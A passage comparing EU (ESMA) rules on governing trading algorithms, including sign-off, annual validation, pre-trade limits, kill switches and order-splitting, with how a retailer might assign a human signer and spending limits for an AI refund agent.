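A vendor cannot make the decision under these rules, because the firm stays fully responsible for any algorithm it buys. ESMA also defines a substantial update broadly, as any change that may alter how the algorithm behaves or how risky it is. Examples include retraining a machine-learning component and switching to another outside provider. If the same rule covered refund agents, the finance director would have to sign off on a new model version, and probably on a vendor's change to a default setting too.

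Article 5 does not require the signer to work outside the trading desk, and the regulation relies on other people to challenge the desk. In the version the European Commission adopted, the risk-management function writes a validation report every year and senior management approves it. Firms must also set limits before an algorithm starts trading and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The retailer's limit on web-server restarts works much the same way.

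Controls can be weak even when someone has signed off on them. When European supervisors reviewed firms' automatic limits on orders in 2024, they found that most firms had these limits but did not always have robust practices. ESMA warns about splitting a large order into small ones that each pass the limit. A customer could get around the retailer's limit in the same way by claiming a $300 refund in three parts, so the $100 limit in the table applies to the whole order.

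The European rule also applies at an earlier stage than the retailer's promotion decision. An algorithm that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the rule. But if the algorithm sets the price, quantity or timing of an order, ESMA counts this as algorithmic trading even when a trader authorises the order before it is sent. An agent that works out a refund and waits for someone to click "approve" is similar. Since people often approve such requests without reading them, the retailer should name its signer before the agent drafts its first refund.
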